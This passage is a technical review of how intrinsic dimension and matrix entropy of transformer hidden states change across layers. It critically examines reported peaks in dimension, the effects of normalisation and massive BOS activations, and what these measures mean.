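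Even at layer 0, a sample of hidden states differs from an embedding table. The table contains every vocabulary item once, including padding rows and tokens that never occur in ordinary text. A last-token sample contains only tokens that end one of the texts, and common ones appear many times. The sample will usually lack the most extreme hub rows.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* found that TwoNN and Levina–Bickel agreed in every layer of its six models except layer 0, where Levina–Bickel gave a much higher estimate. In Quemy's tables, the hub raised Levina–Bickel more than TwoNN. The agreement from layer 1 onwards therefore suggests, indirectly, that the effect is mostly confined to the embeddings, but both estimators could still be wrong in the same way.

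A direct check is to plot the distribution of vector lengths in every layer. Quemy compares the 1st-percentile length with the median. It was 46 per cent of the median in Pythia-12B and 84 per cent in Pythia-160M. One can also count how often each hidden state is another's nearest neighbour. If a few short hidden states are the nearest neighbours of most others, the estimate needs correcting.

### Raw, unit-length and normalised vectors

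A researcher can measure the raw hidden states, the same vectors scaled to unit length, or the normalised vectors that the next sublayer receives. Without learned scaling, RMSNorm gives all vectors in a layer the same length, so by the earlier proof the unit-length and normalised vectors have the same dimension, variance shares and CKA.

The learned scaling factors, or gains, break this equivalence because they differ between coordinates. Two hidden states that differ by 1 only in a coordinate with a gain of 0.5 end up 0.5 apart, while two that differ by 1 only in a coordinate with a gain of 2 end up 2 apart, so the gains can change which points are neighbours. *LayerRoPE* (2026) found in 16 models that the gains grow with depth and change relative to one another. Only the growth they share cancels out. LayerNorm also subtracts each vector's mean, which can change distances further.

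| Vectors | What determines a distance | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Raw hidden states | Length and direction | A few long or short vectors can dominate |
| Unit length | Direction only | Vectors with the same direction become copies |
| Normalised, with gains | Direction, weighted by coordinate | The result depends on the sublayer and on how the software stores the gains |

A linear map follows each normalisation, so the gains can be multiplied into that map's weights, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues point out. This doesn't change the model's predictions, but it changes the vectors between the two steps and can change a profile computed from them. Attention and the MLP also have separate gains in most models, so a paper should specify which sublayer's input it measures and whether the gains are included.

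Unit-length vectors avoid both difficulties and are closer than raw vectors to what the model uses. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the next block's computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its scale. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), linear classifiers recognised concepts almost as accurately from unit-length hidden states as from raw ones, while classifiers that used only the length performed close to chance. This was also true in Gemma, where lengths varied much more than in Llama and Qwen.

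Length still matters because it determines how far the next update can turn a token. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) adds that normalisation removes a token's length from a sublayer's input, so the sublayer's update can be too small for one token and too large for another. A raw profile includes differences in length that a unit-length profile leaves out, so comparing the two shows whether a peak or dip depends on them.

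### The false jump at the last layer

In many stored sets of hidden states, the entries for all earlier layers come directly from the residual stream, but the last entry has already gone through the model's final normalisation. The last step of the curve therefore combines the effects of the last layer and the normalisation.

Without gains, the final RMSNorm gives every vector of 4,096 coordinates a length of 64. The length curve jumps up if the vectors were shorter than 64 before it and down if they were longer, and gains can change the final length further. Schulte and Rügamer found that length rose sharply at the last layer of Llama and Mistral and fell sharply at the last layer of Pythia, where the average cosine similarity also dropped.

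Measures that stay the same when every vector is scaled by one common factor can also jump at the final normalisation, because it multiplies each token by a different factor and then multiplies each dimension by its own gain. This may explain part of the steep final drop in Pythia-160M's PC1 share, because Delisle and Tan measured the last value after this normalisation.

Multiplying the stored last-layer vectors by the matrix that produces the token scores shows whether they already include the final normalisation. They do if the result matches the model's own scores before any further adjustment. Recording the last block's output directly avoids this problem. *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026) did this for Qwen2.5-7B, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B and Llama-3.1-8B, measuring lengths at the output of each sampled block, before the final normalisation. If only the stored vectors are available, the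 last point should be left out of the profile or marked as a different kind of measurement.

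## Judging the reported peak in intrinsic dimension

In many transformers, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the hidden states rises at first, peaks in the early or middle layers and then falls. Some researchers interpret the peak as the point where the hidden states have come to encode the meaning of the input. The evidence for the shape of the curve is much stronger than the evidence for its height or for this interpretation.

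### The peak in protein and image models

By 2019, researchers had found a hump-shaped dimension profile in convolutional image networks. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues looked for the same profile in two families of transformers, the protein models ESM-2 and the image generators iGPT. In each block they took the token vectors after the first normalisation, averaged them over the sequence, and applied TwoNN to the averages for 25,299 proteins or 90,000 images.

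In the protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked in the first third of the network and fell to between 5 and 7. It stayed there for more than half of the layers, then rose again towards the output. In the image models, it fell to about 22 at roughly 40 per cent of the depth, and in the two larger models it then rose to a second, flatter peak.

Valeriani and colleagues also looked for the layers that best reflect categories, such as the type of object in an image or the evolutionary family of a protein. They counted how many of each point's nearest neighbours shared its label. The count was highest after the peak, where the dimension was low. In their account, the network first expands the data, and then abstract information emerges as the dimension decreases.

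### The peak in language models

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT, Llama-3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral, five open models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They took 20-token texts from novels (Bookcorpus), Wikipedia articles (WikiText) and the Pile, and applied GRIDE to the last tokens of 10,000 texts at a time.

Intrinsic dimension peaked in all five models. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. The peak began at nearly the same layer for all three corpora. It was lowest for the novels, perhaps because a lower-cased collection of fiction resembles the models' training data least.

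The curves also had a second peak near the output, usually smaller than the first but equally high in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues did not analyse it. It may be partly an artefact, like the late peak that Osman and colleagues saw in samples between the local and global regimes. In ordinary text, some final words will always fall between those regimes. Repeating the measurement with controlled final words would show how much of the second peak remains.

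Other groups have found the first peak in different models and samples. Joshi and colleagues found a hump across their 28 models, most clearly in the MLP outputs. Even Schulte and Rügamer, who reject the usual interpretation, saw the estimates rise and then fall slightly in their three language models.

### Shuffled texts and untrained models

To test whether the peak depends on language, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of each corpus and drew new 20-token texts from the result. On these texts, the estimated dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak even on intact text. As Pythia trained from step 512 to the last step, 143,000, the dimension rose in all layers and the peak became more pronounced. In these tests, therefore, the peak appeared only when a trained model processed intact text.

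The diversity of final words can strongly affect a last-token estimate, but it should not explain the contrast with shuffled text. The intact texts stop at arbitrary points, so their final words follow the overall token frequencies of the corpus. Shuffling preserves those frequencies, so both samples should end in about the same mix of words.

The change of neighbourhood scale, k, between intact and shuffled texts is a more serious concern. With the values of 64 and 256 that Cheng and colleagues used for Llama on the novels, a word that ends 100 of the 10,000 texts is in the local regime in one sample and in the global regime in the other. The direction of the effect is hard to predict, because a larger k lowers estimates of high dimensions but also moves more words into the global regime, where estimates are higher.

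In Cheng and colleagues' list of scales, k is larger for the shuffled texts in six of the 15 combinations of model and corpus, smaller in six and the same in three. Two of those three are OPT and Pythia on the novels. They report that even on this corpus, where the peaks are lowest, intact texts had a significantly higher intrinsic dimension than shuffled ones. The contrast therefore does not depend on a change of k, at least in these two models.

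The training comparison has a similar weakness. On the Pile and WikiText, k was 8 for the checkpoint at step 512 but 64 or 128 for later checkpoints. On the novels it was 64 throughout, but the published curves average over all three corpora. A separate plot for the novels would show how the peak grows at constant scale.

The shuffling result also holds only for last-token samples, because shuffling raised the dimension within single prompts. It therefore describes how the model separates different texts, not how it arranges the tokens within one text.

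### Distortions that the evidence rules out

The peak appears with TwoNN, Levina–Bickel and GRIDE, so the choice of formula does not create it. However, all three assume uniform density around each point and could share an error. They also tend to underestimate high dimensions, which would flatten a real peak. This bias could create a false peak only if the shape of the point cloud also changed with depth.

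The peak also appears across a wide range of k. Schulte and Rügamer averaged estimates over six values of k from 2 to 64, and Osman and colleagues plotted six values from 16 to 512 separately. But in high dimensions, these values cover only a narrow range of distances, so the peak could still disappear at much larger or smaller distances.

Near-copies among texts with the same final word could lower the estimate in the first layers and so create a false rise. The experiments of Osman and colleagues make this unlikely to be the main explanation. Their most diverse sample had 10,000 texts with 10,000 different final nouns, so it contained few near-copies, although two nouns can still end in the same token. In their least diverse sample, all 10,000 texts ended in the same noun. Osman and colleagues describe the central peak in Qwen3-8B as relatively stable across samples and scales, so neither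 repeated final words nor a varied vocabulary is necessary for it.

Massive activations probably also have little effect on these curves. A last-token sample normally excludes the BOS token. In Mistral-7B, one of Cheng's five models, some texts will end in another word with massive activations, such as "and". But a small group of displaced points hardly changes a neighbour-based estimate as long as the group has more than k points.

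The final normalisation can change the last point of the profile, and so the size of the final drop, but it cannot affect a peak at layer 10.

### Distortions that nobody has tested

The most important gap in the evidence for the peak is the effect of outlier dimensions. A coordinate that varies much more than the others largely decides which hidden states are neighbours, and it can lower the estimated dimension. Most of the last layer's outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. If they emerge gradually in the second half of the network, they could cause part of the decline after the peak, even if the remaining coordinates become no simpler. Standardising every coordinate and repeating the estimate would test this, but no published last-token profile seems to compare estimates with and without standardisation.

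Unequal vector lengths within a layer might also create the peak, because a few short hidden states can distort the neighbour distances. Valeriani and colleagues provide indirect evidence against this. They still found the peak when they measured vectors after normalisation, which removes most differences in length between tokens. But they studied proteins and images, and they averaged the vectors over each sequence, which can make the lengths differ again. Testing this for language models would require scaling the last-token hidden states to unit length and comparing the resulting curve with the raw one.

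Both tests need only hidden states that researchers already compute for the ordinary profile.

### Peak height and model size

Studies measure peak heights on different samples, so only comparisons within a study are informative. The table shows two studies that report numbers for several sizes of the same model family. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* pools the hidden states of every token position in a set of Wikipedia passages, while Valeriani and colleagues used one averaged vector per protein or image.

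| Model family | Parameters | Points per layer | TwoNN peak | Levina–Bickel peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | 35M / 650M / 3B | 25,299 | 20 / 25 / 32 | not reported |
| iGPT (images) | 76M / 455M / 1.4B | 90,000 | 25 / 28 / 32 | not reported |
| GPT-2 | 124M / 1.5B | about 1,800 | 19.2 / 20.2 | 23.1 / 27.0 |
| OPT | 125M / 1.3B | about 1,800 | 19.5 / 20.9 | 25.0 / 29.1 |
| Pythia | 160M / 1B | about 1,800 | 21.7 / 22.1 | 27.0 / 29.8 |

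The peak is clearly higher in larger protein and image models. In the three language model families, how much it grows depends on the estimator. From the smaller to the larger model, the TwoNN peak rises by 2 to 7 per cent and the Levina–Bickel peak by 10 to 17 per cent. With 1,800 points, the random error in the difference between two TwoNN estimates is about 3 per cent, so the TwoNN result for Pythia is compatible with no growth.

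*Latent Semantic Manifolds* emphasises how similar the six TwoNN peaks are. That similarity may partly come from the small sample, because TwoNN underestimates high dimensions more when it has fewer points, which shrinks real differences between models. Pooling tokens adds another difficulty, because a token's nearest neighbours can come from its own passage or from another one.

Cheng and colleagues compared Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters on WikiText. All three had similar profiles, and the peak grew with model size, much more from 2.8 to 6.9 billion parameters than from 6.9 to 12 billion. They used k = 64 for the two smaller models but k = 32 for the largest, so the second increase may be partly due to the change in k.

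Osman and colleagues study eight models, including four Pythia sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, but they compare these sizes to test where the local regime ends. They show estimates at only four layers for each size, too few to locate a peak or measure its height.

A few unusual vectors can also produce a trend with model size, as they largely did in Pythia's token-embedding tables. Larger language models may well have higher peaks, but a convincing test would use the same texts, number of points and k for every size, and repeat the estimate after scaling the vectors to unit length.

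The height of the peak depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a reported height describes a model on a particular set of texts. Janapati and Ji put worked examples before each question and measured the dimension at the last token. In Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B, the dimension averaged over layers generally rose until there were about 5 to 10 examples, then levelled off or fell.

### Why the true dimension cannot rise

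Schulte and Rügamer raise a more basic objection. They argue that the quantity these estimators are supposed to measure cannot increase from one layer to the next. The quantity is the pointwise dimension. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a randomly drawn hidden state lies within distance r of the hidden state x. The pointwise dimension at x is

d(x) = limit of ln μ(B(x, r)) / ln r as r → 0

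If the probability grows like r to the power d, this limit is d.

Their theorem concerns Lipschitz functions. A function is Lipschitz if there is a fixed number L such that two outputs are never more than L times as far apart as their inputs. Linear maps, the usual activation functions, normalisation and residual additions are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of them.

The proof compares two balls. Every point within distance ρ of x ends up within distance Lρ of f(x), so the ball of radius Lρ around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. Let ν be the distribution of the outputs. For small radii the logarithms are negative, which reverses the inequality:

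ln ν(B(f(x), Lρ)) / ln(Lρ) ≤ ln μ(B(x, ρ)) / (ln ρ + ln L)

As ρ goes to zero, ln ρ goes to minus infinity and the constant ln L becomes negligible by comparison. The left side approaches the dimension at f(x), and the right side approaches the dimension at x. The dimension after the layer is therefore at most the dimension before it. Schulte and Rügamer prove the same bound for the Hausdorff dimension, which describes a whole set instead of a single point, and for data on several separate surfaces.

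Their appendix lists several exceptions. Operations with sudden jumps, such as rounding values to a few fixed levels or keeping only the k largest scores, are not Lipschitz. Standard attention is Lipschitz on any bounded set of inputs, but not if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In modern language models, attention receives normalised vectors, whose lengths are bounded, so it is unlikely to raise the intrinsic dimension.

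For language models, they add a second argument that does not need the Lipschitz condition. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts, so each hidden state that can occur has positive probability. A ball around that state has at least that probability, however small its radius r. The numerator of the definition therefore stays bounded while ln r goes to minus infinity, so the dimension is zero in every layer.

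This is correct, but it concerns distances that no sample can resolve. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens, and a typical study measures 10,000 of them. One could object that the same argument gives sets of stored images dimension zero, since pixels take finitely many values. Schulte and Rügamer answer that pixels approximate a continuous scene, whereas words are discrete by nature. That is a reasonable distinction about what the data represent, but an estimator receives a finite set of points in both cases.

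### Two replies to the theorem

The two replies below are inferences from the paper's definitions and do not come from a published source.

The constant L disappears from the proof only in the limit, and its effect can be large at the distances between real neighbours. Suppose L is 10, ρ is 0.01 and the probability in the smaller ball is exactly ρ to the power d. The right side of the inequality is then 2d, so a dimension computed from a ball of this size could double without violating the theorem. With ρ at 10⁻¹⁰, the right side is only 1.11d.

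A numerical version of the narrow ribbon from the introduction shows how this could happen. It has 10,000 points scattered evenly over a strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 wide. A point's nearest neighbour is typically 0.05 away, five times the strip's width, so nearly all neighbours lie along the strip's length and TwoNN gives a dimension slightly above one. If a layer then stretches only the width, by a factor of 1,000, the strip becomes 10 units wide and nearest neighbours are about 0.5 apart. TwoNN now gives almost two, although the strip was already two-dimensional before the stretch.

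Nothing in the paper's appendices excludes this case. One result is that a map preserves dimension if it and its inverse are both Lipschitz, which is true of the stretching. Another is that the TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates approach the pointwise dimension as the sample size goes to infinity and the neighbour distances go to zero, but neither result covers 10,000 points at a fixed spacing.

Schulte and Rügamer are therefore right that the published curves do not track the limit. But on the strip, both estimates correctly describe how the points are arranged at the scale of the distances between neighbours. This casts doubt on their proposed test for future estimators, that estimates should never rise across the layers of a Lipschitz network, because an estimator that describes the strip correctly at both stages would fail it.

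The second reply is that the theorem treats each layer as a function of the points measured at the previous one, but in a last-token sample the next hidden state also depends on the earlier tokens, which aren't measured. Suppose a text has two tokens, each with one independent, continuously varying number, a for the first token and b for the second. The second token's state starts as (b, 0), and attention then copies a into the empty coordinate, giving (b, a). The dimension of the last-token cloud rises from one to two, even though the states of both tokens taken together had dimension two all along.

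The theorem still holds for this full set. For a 20-token text in a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, it would limit the dimension of a vector with 81,920 numbers. It does not rule out the last-token part of that vector gaining dimensions from the rest.

Schulte and Rügamer note that a hidden state depends on the previous layer's states at all positions up to its own, but they do not discuss what this implies for the theorem. Their zero-dimension proof avoids the problem because it defines each hidden state as a function of the whole prompt and a position. For language models, that proof is enough to show the estimates are not the limit. The theorem applies more directly to their convolutional networks, where they measured complete layers. Applying it to their vision transformers leaves the same gap as for the language models, since Schulte and Rügamer used a single token per image.

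### What the layers at the peak might be doing

Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the hidden states of each layer to test what information it contains. In three tasks on grammar and meaning, the classifiers had to detect swapped neighbouring words, joined clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one. Accuracy on these tasks was generally at or near its highest within the peak. From about the start of the peak onward, sentence length became harder to recover. Simple linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and for toxic comments also reached their final accuracy within the peak.

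In four of the models, intrinsic dimension and classifier accuracy both peak in the early-to-middle layers, which could be a coincidence. OPT is the best evidence that the two are connected, because its dimension peaks about ten layers later than in the other models and its classifier accuracy also peaks later. This is more informative than the agreement among the other four, but it comes from only one model.

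The classifiers stayed accurate after the peak, when the dimension had fallen again. Retaining the information therefore does not require a high dimension, even if computing it does. This may also help to reconcile Cheng's results with those of Valeriani and colleagues, who found the clearest categories after the peak. A trained classifier can use only the useful directions, whereas a count of nearest neighbours gives weight to every direction in which the points vary, so its results may improve only once the irrelevant variation has shrunk. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the different methods explain part of the disagreement.

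Joshi and colleagues instead connect the peak with the point where the model's answer to a multiple-choice question settles. They converted each layer's hidden states into scores for the possible answers, and in most models the peak came at or slightly before the layer where the answer settled. Both accounts could be right, since the last token may well behave differently when it has to produce an answer than when it ends an arbitrary text fragment. But the location of the peak alone is not enough to distinguish the two accounts.

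Cheng and colleagues also report that the peak starts earlier in models that predict the next word better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) across 15 combinations of model and corpus. The start of the peak hardly differs between corpora, so the 15 cases are not independent and the evidence is close to a comparison of five models. With only five models, a correlation of 0.7 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about 23 per cent of the time. The link between higher peaks and better prediction was weaker, with a correlation of −0.46 between peak height and prediction error (p = 0.09).

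A higher dimension does not generally mean better performance either. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned models on a task and compared them with the same models given worked examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned models usually had lower dimensions and were more accurate. On film-review sentiment, they averaged 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 83 per cent for the models given ten examples.

All of this evidence is correlational. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing layers or restricting their dimension during processing, which would test whether the model needs the expansion. Schulte and Rügamer interpret the curve more modestly, as mainly reflecting how widely variance spreads over directions, because a matrix-entropy profile rises and falls with the dimension estimates in the same models.

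### Shape, height and meaning

The rise in intrinsic dimension to a peak in the early or middle layers is well established for last-token samples from language models. The peak appears with several estimators, at many values of k, and with very different sets of final words, and it disappears in untrained models. The later part of the curve is less certain, because outlier dimensions may contribute to the decline and changing word clusters may contribute to the second peak.

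**Height.** A peak of 20 or 40 is an estimate for one sample at one scale, not the dimension of a surface on which the hidden states lie. Comparing peak heights between models is meaningful only if the texts, sample size and k are the same. The peak probably grows with model size in some families, but this is unproven as a general rule.

The peak depends on training and on coherent text, so it reflects something the model has learned. Grammatical and semantic information becomes easy to read out at about the same depth. It is still unclear whether the rise in dimension produces that information or only accompanies the mixing of context into the last token.

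## Judging the reported drop in entropy in the middle layers

Matrix entropy computed over all the tokens of one text falls in the early layers of many language models, stays low through the middle and rises again near the output. *Layer by Layer* (Skean and colleagues, 2025) described this profile and connected it with the good results of middle layers on embedding tasks, which compare or classify texts by their vectors. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces the drop to massive activations, usually at the BOS token. Its proof and experiments are convincing on this point. They also imply that the uncorrected entropy curve contains very little information about the other tokens.

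### The valley and its mirror image

The matrix X holds a within-prompt sample, with one row per token and the BOS token in the first row. The matrix entropy H is computed from the squares of its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …. This version of the calculation does not subtract the mean first, so the top share p₁, which comes from σ₁², is a share of the total squared length rather than of the variance.

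In *The Shape of Learning* (2023), Razzhigaev and colleagues had plotted the top direction's share, which they called anisotropy, and found values above 0.9 in the middle layers. For the same matrix, a high top share and a low entropy are almost the same finding. In a text of 512 tokens, entropy can reach 9 bits if all directions are equally strong, but it cannot exceed 1.4 bits if the top share is 0.9.

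### How one long vector forces the entropy down

Let M be the squared length of the BOS vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all other token vectors. Let θᵢ be the angle between token i and the BOS token, and let α be the average of cos²θᵢ over the other tokens, weighted by their squared lengths. The theorem of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues is

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

σ₁² is the largest sum of squared projections of the token vectors onto any single direction. In the direction of the BOS vector, the BOS token contributes M to this sum and the other tokens contribute αR, so σ₁² is at least M + αR.

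All squared lengths together add up to M + R. With c = M/R, the top share therefore satisfies

p₁ ≥ (c + α)/(c + 1)

Equivalently, σ₁² is at least (c + α)/(1 − α) times the sum of all the other squared singular values. Call the lower limit on the top share p. Entropy is highest if the remaining 1 − p is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of the matrix. This gives

H ≤ −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) log(r − 1)

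One step in the published proof of this corollary works only if p is above about 0.37, but the inequality also holds for smaller p.

To apply the bound, suppose the vectors of all tokens except BOS have the same length and are at right angles to the BOS vector, so α is zero. The table gives the smallest possible top share for three text lengths, and the highest possible entropy for one of them.

| BOS length relative to other tokens | Top share, 64 tokens | Top share, 512 tokens | Top share, 4,096 tokens | Maximum entropy, 512 tokens |
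|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 8.2 bits |
| 100 times | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.72 bits |
| 1,000 times | 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.996 | 0.01 bits |

In a text of 512 tokens, a BOS vector 1,000 times as long as the others reduces the entropy to almost zero. If it is only ten times as long, the entropy can still exceed 90 per cent of its maximum, even though the vector would look like an extreme outlier in a plot of vector lengths.

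Text length affects the entropy for the same reason it affects the PC1 share. BOS is guaranteed to supply at least half of the total squared norm only if its norm is at least √(T − 1) times every other token's, where T is the number of tokens. That factor is about 23 for 512 tokens and 64 for 4,096.

The alignment term α matters when a text contains several tokens with massive activations. In the LLaMA2-7B example from the discussion of attention sinks, the first token had a length of about 3,044 and the second about 933, and they pointed in almost the same direction. If the text has 510 more tokens with a typical length of 13, the first token alone guarantees a top share of at least 0.91. Including the second token through α raises that bound to 0.99. The theorem therefore already covers several massive tokens when they are parallel, although Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe the restriction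 to a single massive token as a limitation of their analysis.

Centring would hardly reduce the effect of a massive BOS vector, as in other samples with a few displaced points. It does remove whatever the ordinary tokens have in common, which is too small to notice next to the BOS vector but becomes important once that vector is gone.

### Timing across models

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured the length of the BOS vector, entropy and attention sinks in Pythia-410M, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-7B and Bloom-1.7B. They averaged over 7,500 school mathematics problems with their solutions, and counted a head as having a sink if BOS received at least 30 per cent of its attention on average. The BOS vector typically became very long in layers 0 to 5. Entropy collapsed and sinks spread at about the same depth. In Pythia-410M this happened at layer 5 for every input. Code, web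 pages and harder mathematics problems produced similar curves. During the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B, all three appeared together around step 1,000 of 143,000.

Correlations between layer-to-layer changes measure the timing. Across models, changes in BOS length had an average correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and of 0.58 with changes in the share of heads with a sink one layer later. The first figure is less informative than it seems, because entropy must fall mathematically once BOS is hundreds of times longer than the other tokens. The theorem doesn't cover attention, so the link to sinks is an empirical finding, though the correlation is weaker. Llama-3-8B also distorts both averages, because its BOS vector is already very long in almost every layer and hardly changes between them.

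Better evidence for the theorem is how close its upper limit on entropy comes to the measured entropy. In Pythia-410M, averaged over 100 texts, the two almost coincided in the middle layers. The limit was loose in the early layers, where the BOS token was not yet an outlier. Leaving out α barely weakened the limit.

Gemma-7B has the same drop in entropy for a different reason. Its token vectors are already long at the embedding layer. The vectors for tokens other than BOS then shrink in the early layers and lengthen again near the output, so the drop can occur without the BOS vector growing. This fits the bound, which depends on the ratio M/R and not on M alone.

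The same ratio also explains much of the recovery in entropy. From about 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, the ordinary token vectors get longer while the BOS vector stays level or shrinks. By the last layers, the ratio of BOS length to typical length has dropped from over 1,000 to below 10, so the bound permits a high entropy. This lengthening would raise the entropy even if the ordinary tokens became no more varied.

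### Removing the massive activation from Llama-3-8B

Timing alone cannot establish a cause, so Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues intervened in Llama-3-8B by setting the first layer's feed-forward output to zero for the BOS token only. The attention sublayer in that layer still updated BOS.

| | Unchanged model | BOS update removed |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy in the valley | 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Heads with a BOS sink | 85 to 100% | 0% |
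| BOS length relative to other tokens | at least 100 times | at most 2 times |

In Qwen2-7B and Pythia-410M, massive activations build up in more than one stage. Removing one stage weakened the drop in entropy. Removing all of them eliminated it, which required intervening in layers 3 and 4 of Qwen2-7B and layers 0, 5, 6 and 7 of Pythia-410M. The effect on attention was less uniform, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues mention cases in which attention sinks persisted although the entropy had recovered.

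The size of the effect in Llama is harder to interpret than its sign because the paper is unclear about units. The text gives the values in bits, but the captions of two other plots label the quantity normalised entropy, which would run from 0 to 1. If the value of 0.5 is in bits, one direction would still hold at least 89 per cent of the total, and the altered model would be almost as compressed as before. If it is half of the maximum, a text of 512 tokens would have the same entropy as about 23 equally strong directions. The second reading is more plausible, because it is hard to see what would concentrate 89 per cent of the total in one direction without a long BOS vector, and the ordinary tokens of Llama-3.1-8B had no dominant direction in Delisle and Tan's exclusion tests.

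The intervention shows that the massive activation causes the drop in the entropy of the whole matrix. It does not show whether the ordinary tokens were compressed in the original model, because it also changes their hidden states. Testing that requires a comparison that leaves the model unchanged.

### Leaving out the BOS row

That comparison would require running the model normally, deleting the BOS row from the stored matrix, and computing the entropy of the remaining rows. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not do this. Their closest test clips the massive values in Pythia-410M to a chosen limit. Lower limits raised the entropy and generally weakened the sinks, but clipping also changes the model and leaves the BOS row in the matrix.

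How much the missing test could reveal follows from a simple identity. If BOS is at right angles to all other tokens, the entropy of the full matrix splits into two parts:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) + (1 − p) · H_rest

where p is the share of BOS and H_rest is the entropy of the matrix without it. The entropy of the ordinary tokens enters with a weight of 1 − p. For a BOS vector 1,000 times as long as the other 511, this weight is 0.0005.

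H_rest is 9 bits if the 511 ordinary tokens all point at right angles to each other, and zero if they all point the same way. The entropy of the full matrix is 0.011 bits in the first case and 0.006 bits in the second, a difference too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 9 bits. A published valley is therefore compatible with either case.

Delisle and Tan's measurements of the PC1 share suggest what the test would find, although they cover single middle layers, pool tokens from many texts and subtract the mean. With the first position excluded, the share is 2.9 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, which implies an entropy of at least 5.1 bits, and 99.7 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, which implies an entropy below 0.1 bits. Deleting only the BOS row would therefore probably remove most of the drop in entropy in Llama but leave it in place in Qwen. Other tokens in Qwen also have massive activations,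 so the test has to exclude every such token.

Centring still affects the result after those tokens are removed. If the remaining vectors have equal lengths and an average cosine of 0.6, the top direction accounts for at least 60 per cent of their total squared length before centring. A drop in entropy that appears only without centring would mean that the tokens of a text move in a common direction while their differences remain as varied as before.

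The erratum to *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* makes a related correction. Excluding the boundary tokens gave a higher effective dimension, which still rose and then fell across the layers. This measure differs from the entropy discussed in this section. The paper draws a smooth curve through the token vectors of each protein, rotates the curves to match, and computes a participation ratio from the differences between 1,377 proteins. With a boundary token included, every curve has a long jump at one end, which probably made the proteins look more alike. The result is weak evidence about the entropy valley because it concerns differences between proteins rather than between the tokens of one protein, and because the profile that survived is a hump, not a dip.

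### Why last-token entropy rises instead

Schulte and Rügamer found almost the opposite curve with the same entropy formula. For last tokens in their three language models, entropy rose strongly in the early layers and fell in the later ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the valley in one of the same models, Pythia-6.9B, so a difference between models cannot explain the disagreement.

A last-token sample normally contains no BOS token, so a massive activation can form on that token at layer 5 without appearing in the sample.

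The design also probably explains the early rise. At layer 0, the sample contains duplicates, so it has at most as many independent directions as there are different final tokens. The vectors then spread out as attention adds each text's context. Meanwhile, the BOS vector can become longer than all the others in its text. Entropy then rises across the final tokens of different texts but falls within each text, and both calculations are correct.

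A second difference is that Schulte and Rügamer centre the vectors by subtracting the mean before computing the entropy. In Pythia, the average cosine between last-token vectors is about 0.8. If the vectors have similar lengths, the largest eigenvalue of an uncentred matrix would account for at least 0.8 of the total, and the entropy would be at most 3.1 bits, compared with a limit of almost 12 bits after centring. Without centring, their curve would have been considerably flatter, but the rise would not necessarily have become a fall, because the average cosine hardly changes with depth.

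The texts also differ, so the published curves do not isolate any one cause. One could separate the causes by running the model once on a single set of texts and computing the within-prompt entropy with and without the massive tokens, the last-token entropy, and centred and uncentred versions of each. If the within-prompt valley disappears when the massive tokens are left out, they explain the contradiction. A shallower valley may well remain in the uncentred version, since Viswanathan and colleagues found that the tokens of one prompt become more similar across Llama's layers. That remaining valley would come from the ordinary tokens, whose effect cannot be separated from that of the massive tokens in the raw curve.

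### Does compression help embedding tasks?

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues base a theory of how transformers process their input on the drop in entropy in the middle layers. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, the layers from about 20 to 85 per cent of the depth compress it, and the last layers refine it for predicting the next token. Part of this theory rests on attention patterns and does not depend on the entropy curve. Attention is spread over many tokens in the first few layers and becomes much more concentrated when massive activations appear.

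Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues argue that compression helps embedding tasks because a low-dimensional representation keeps the main content and discards irrelevant detail. As evidence, they trained linear classifiers on every layer of five models and ran 32 tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of embedding tests. Results peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth and were 10 to 20 per cent better there than in early or late layers, but next-token prediction kept improving with depth up to the last layer.

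The coincidence in depth is weak support, because the compression phase covers 65 per cent of the network and a peak at a random depth would fall inside it about two times out of three. The proposed mechanism is also incomplete, because low entropy within a text does not imply that the vectors used for an embedding task lie in few directions. The task uses one vector per text, and its success depends on how the vectors of different texts are arranged. The low entropy describes the tokens within one text, and arises mainly because one token's vector is long. In the last-token samples of Schulte and Rügamer, the vectors of different texts spread over more directions in the early layers, where the within-prompt entropy falls.

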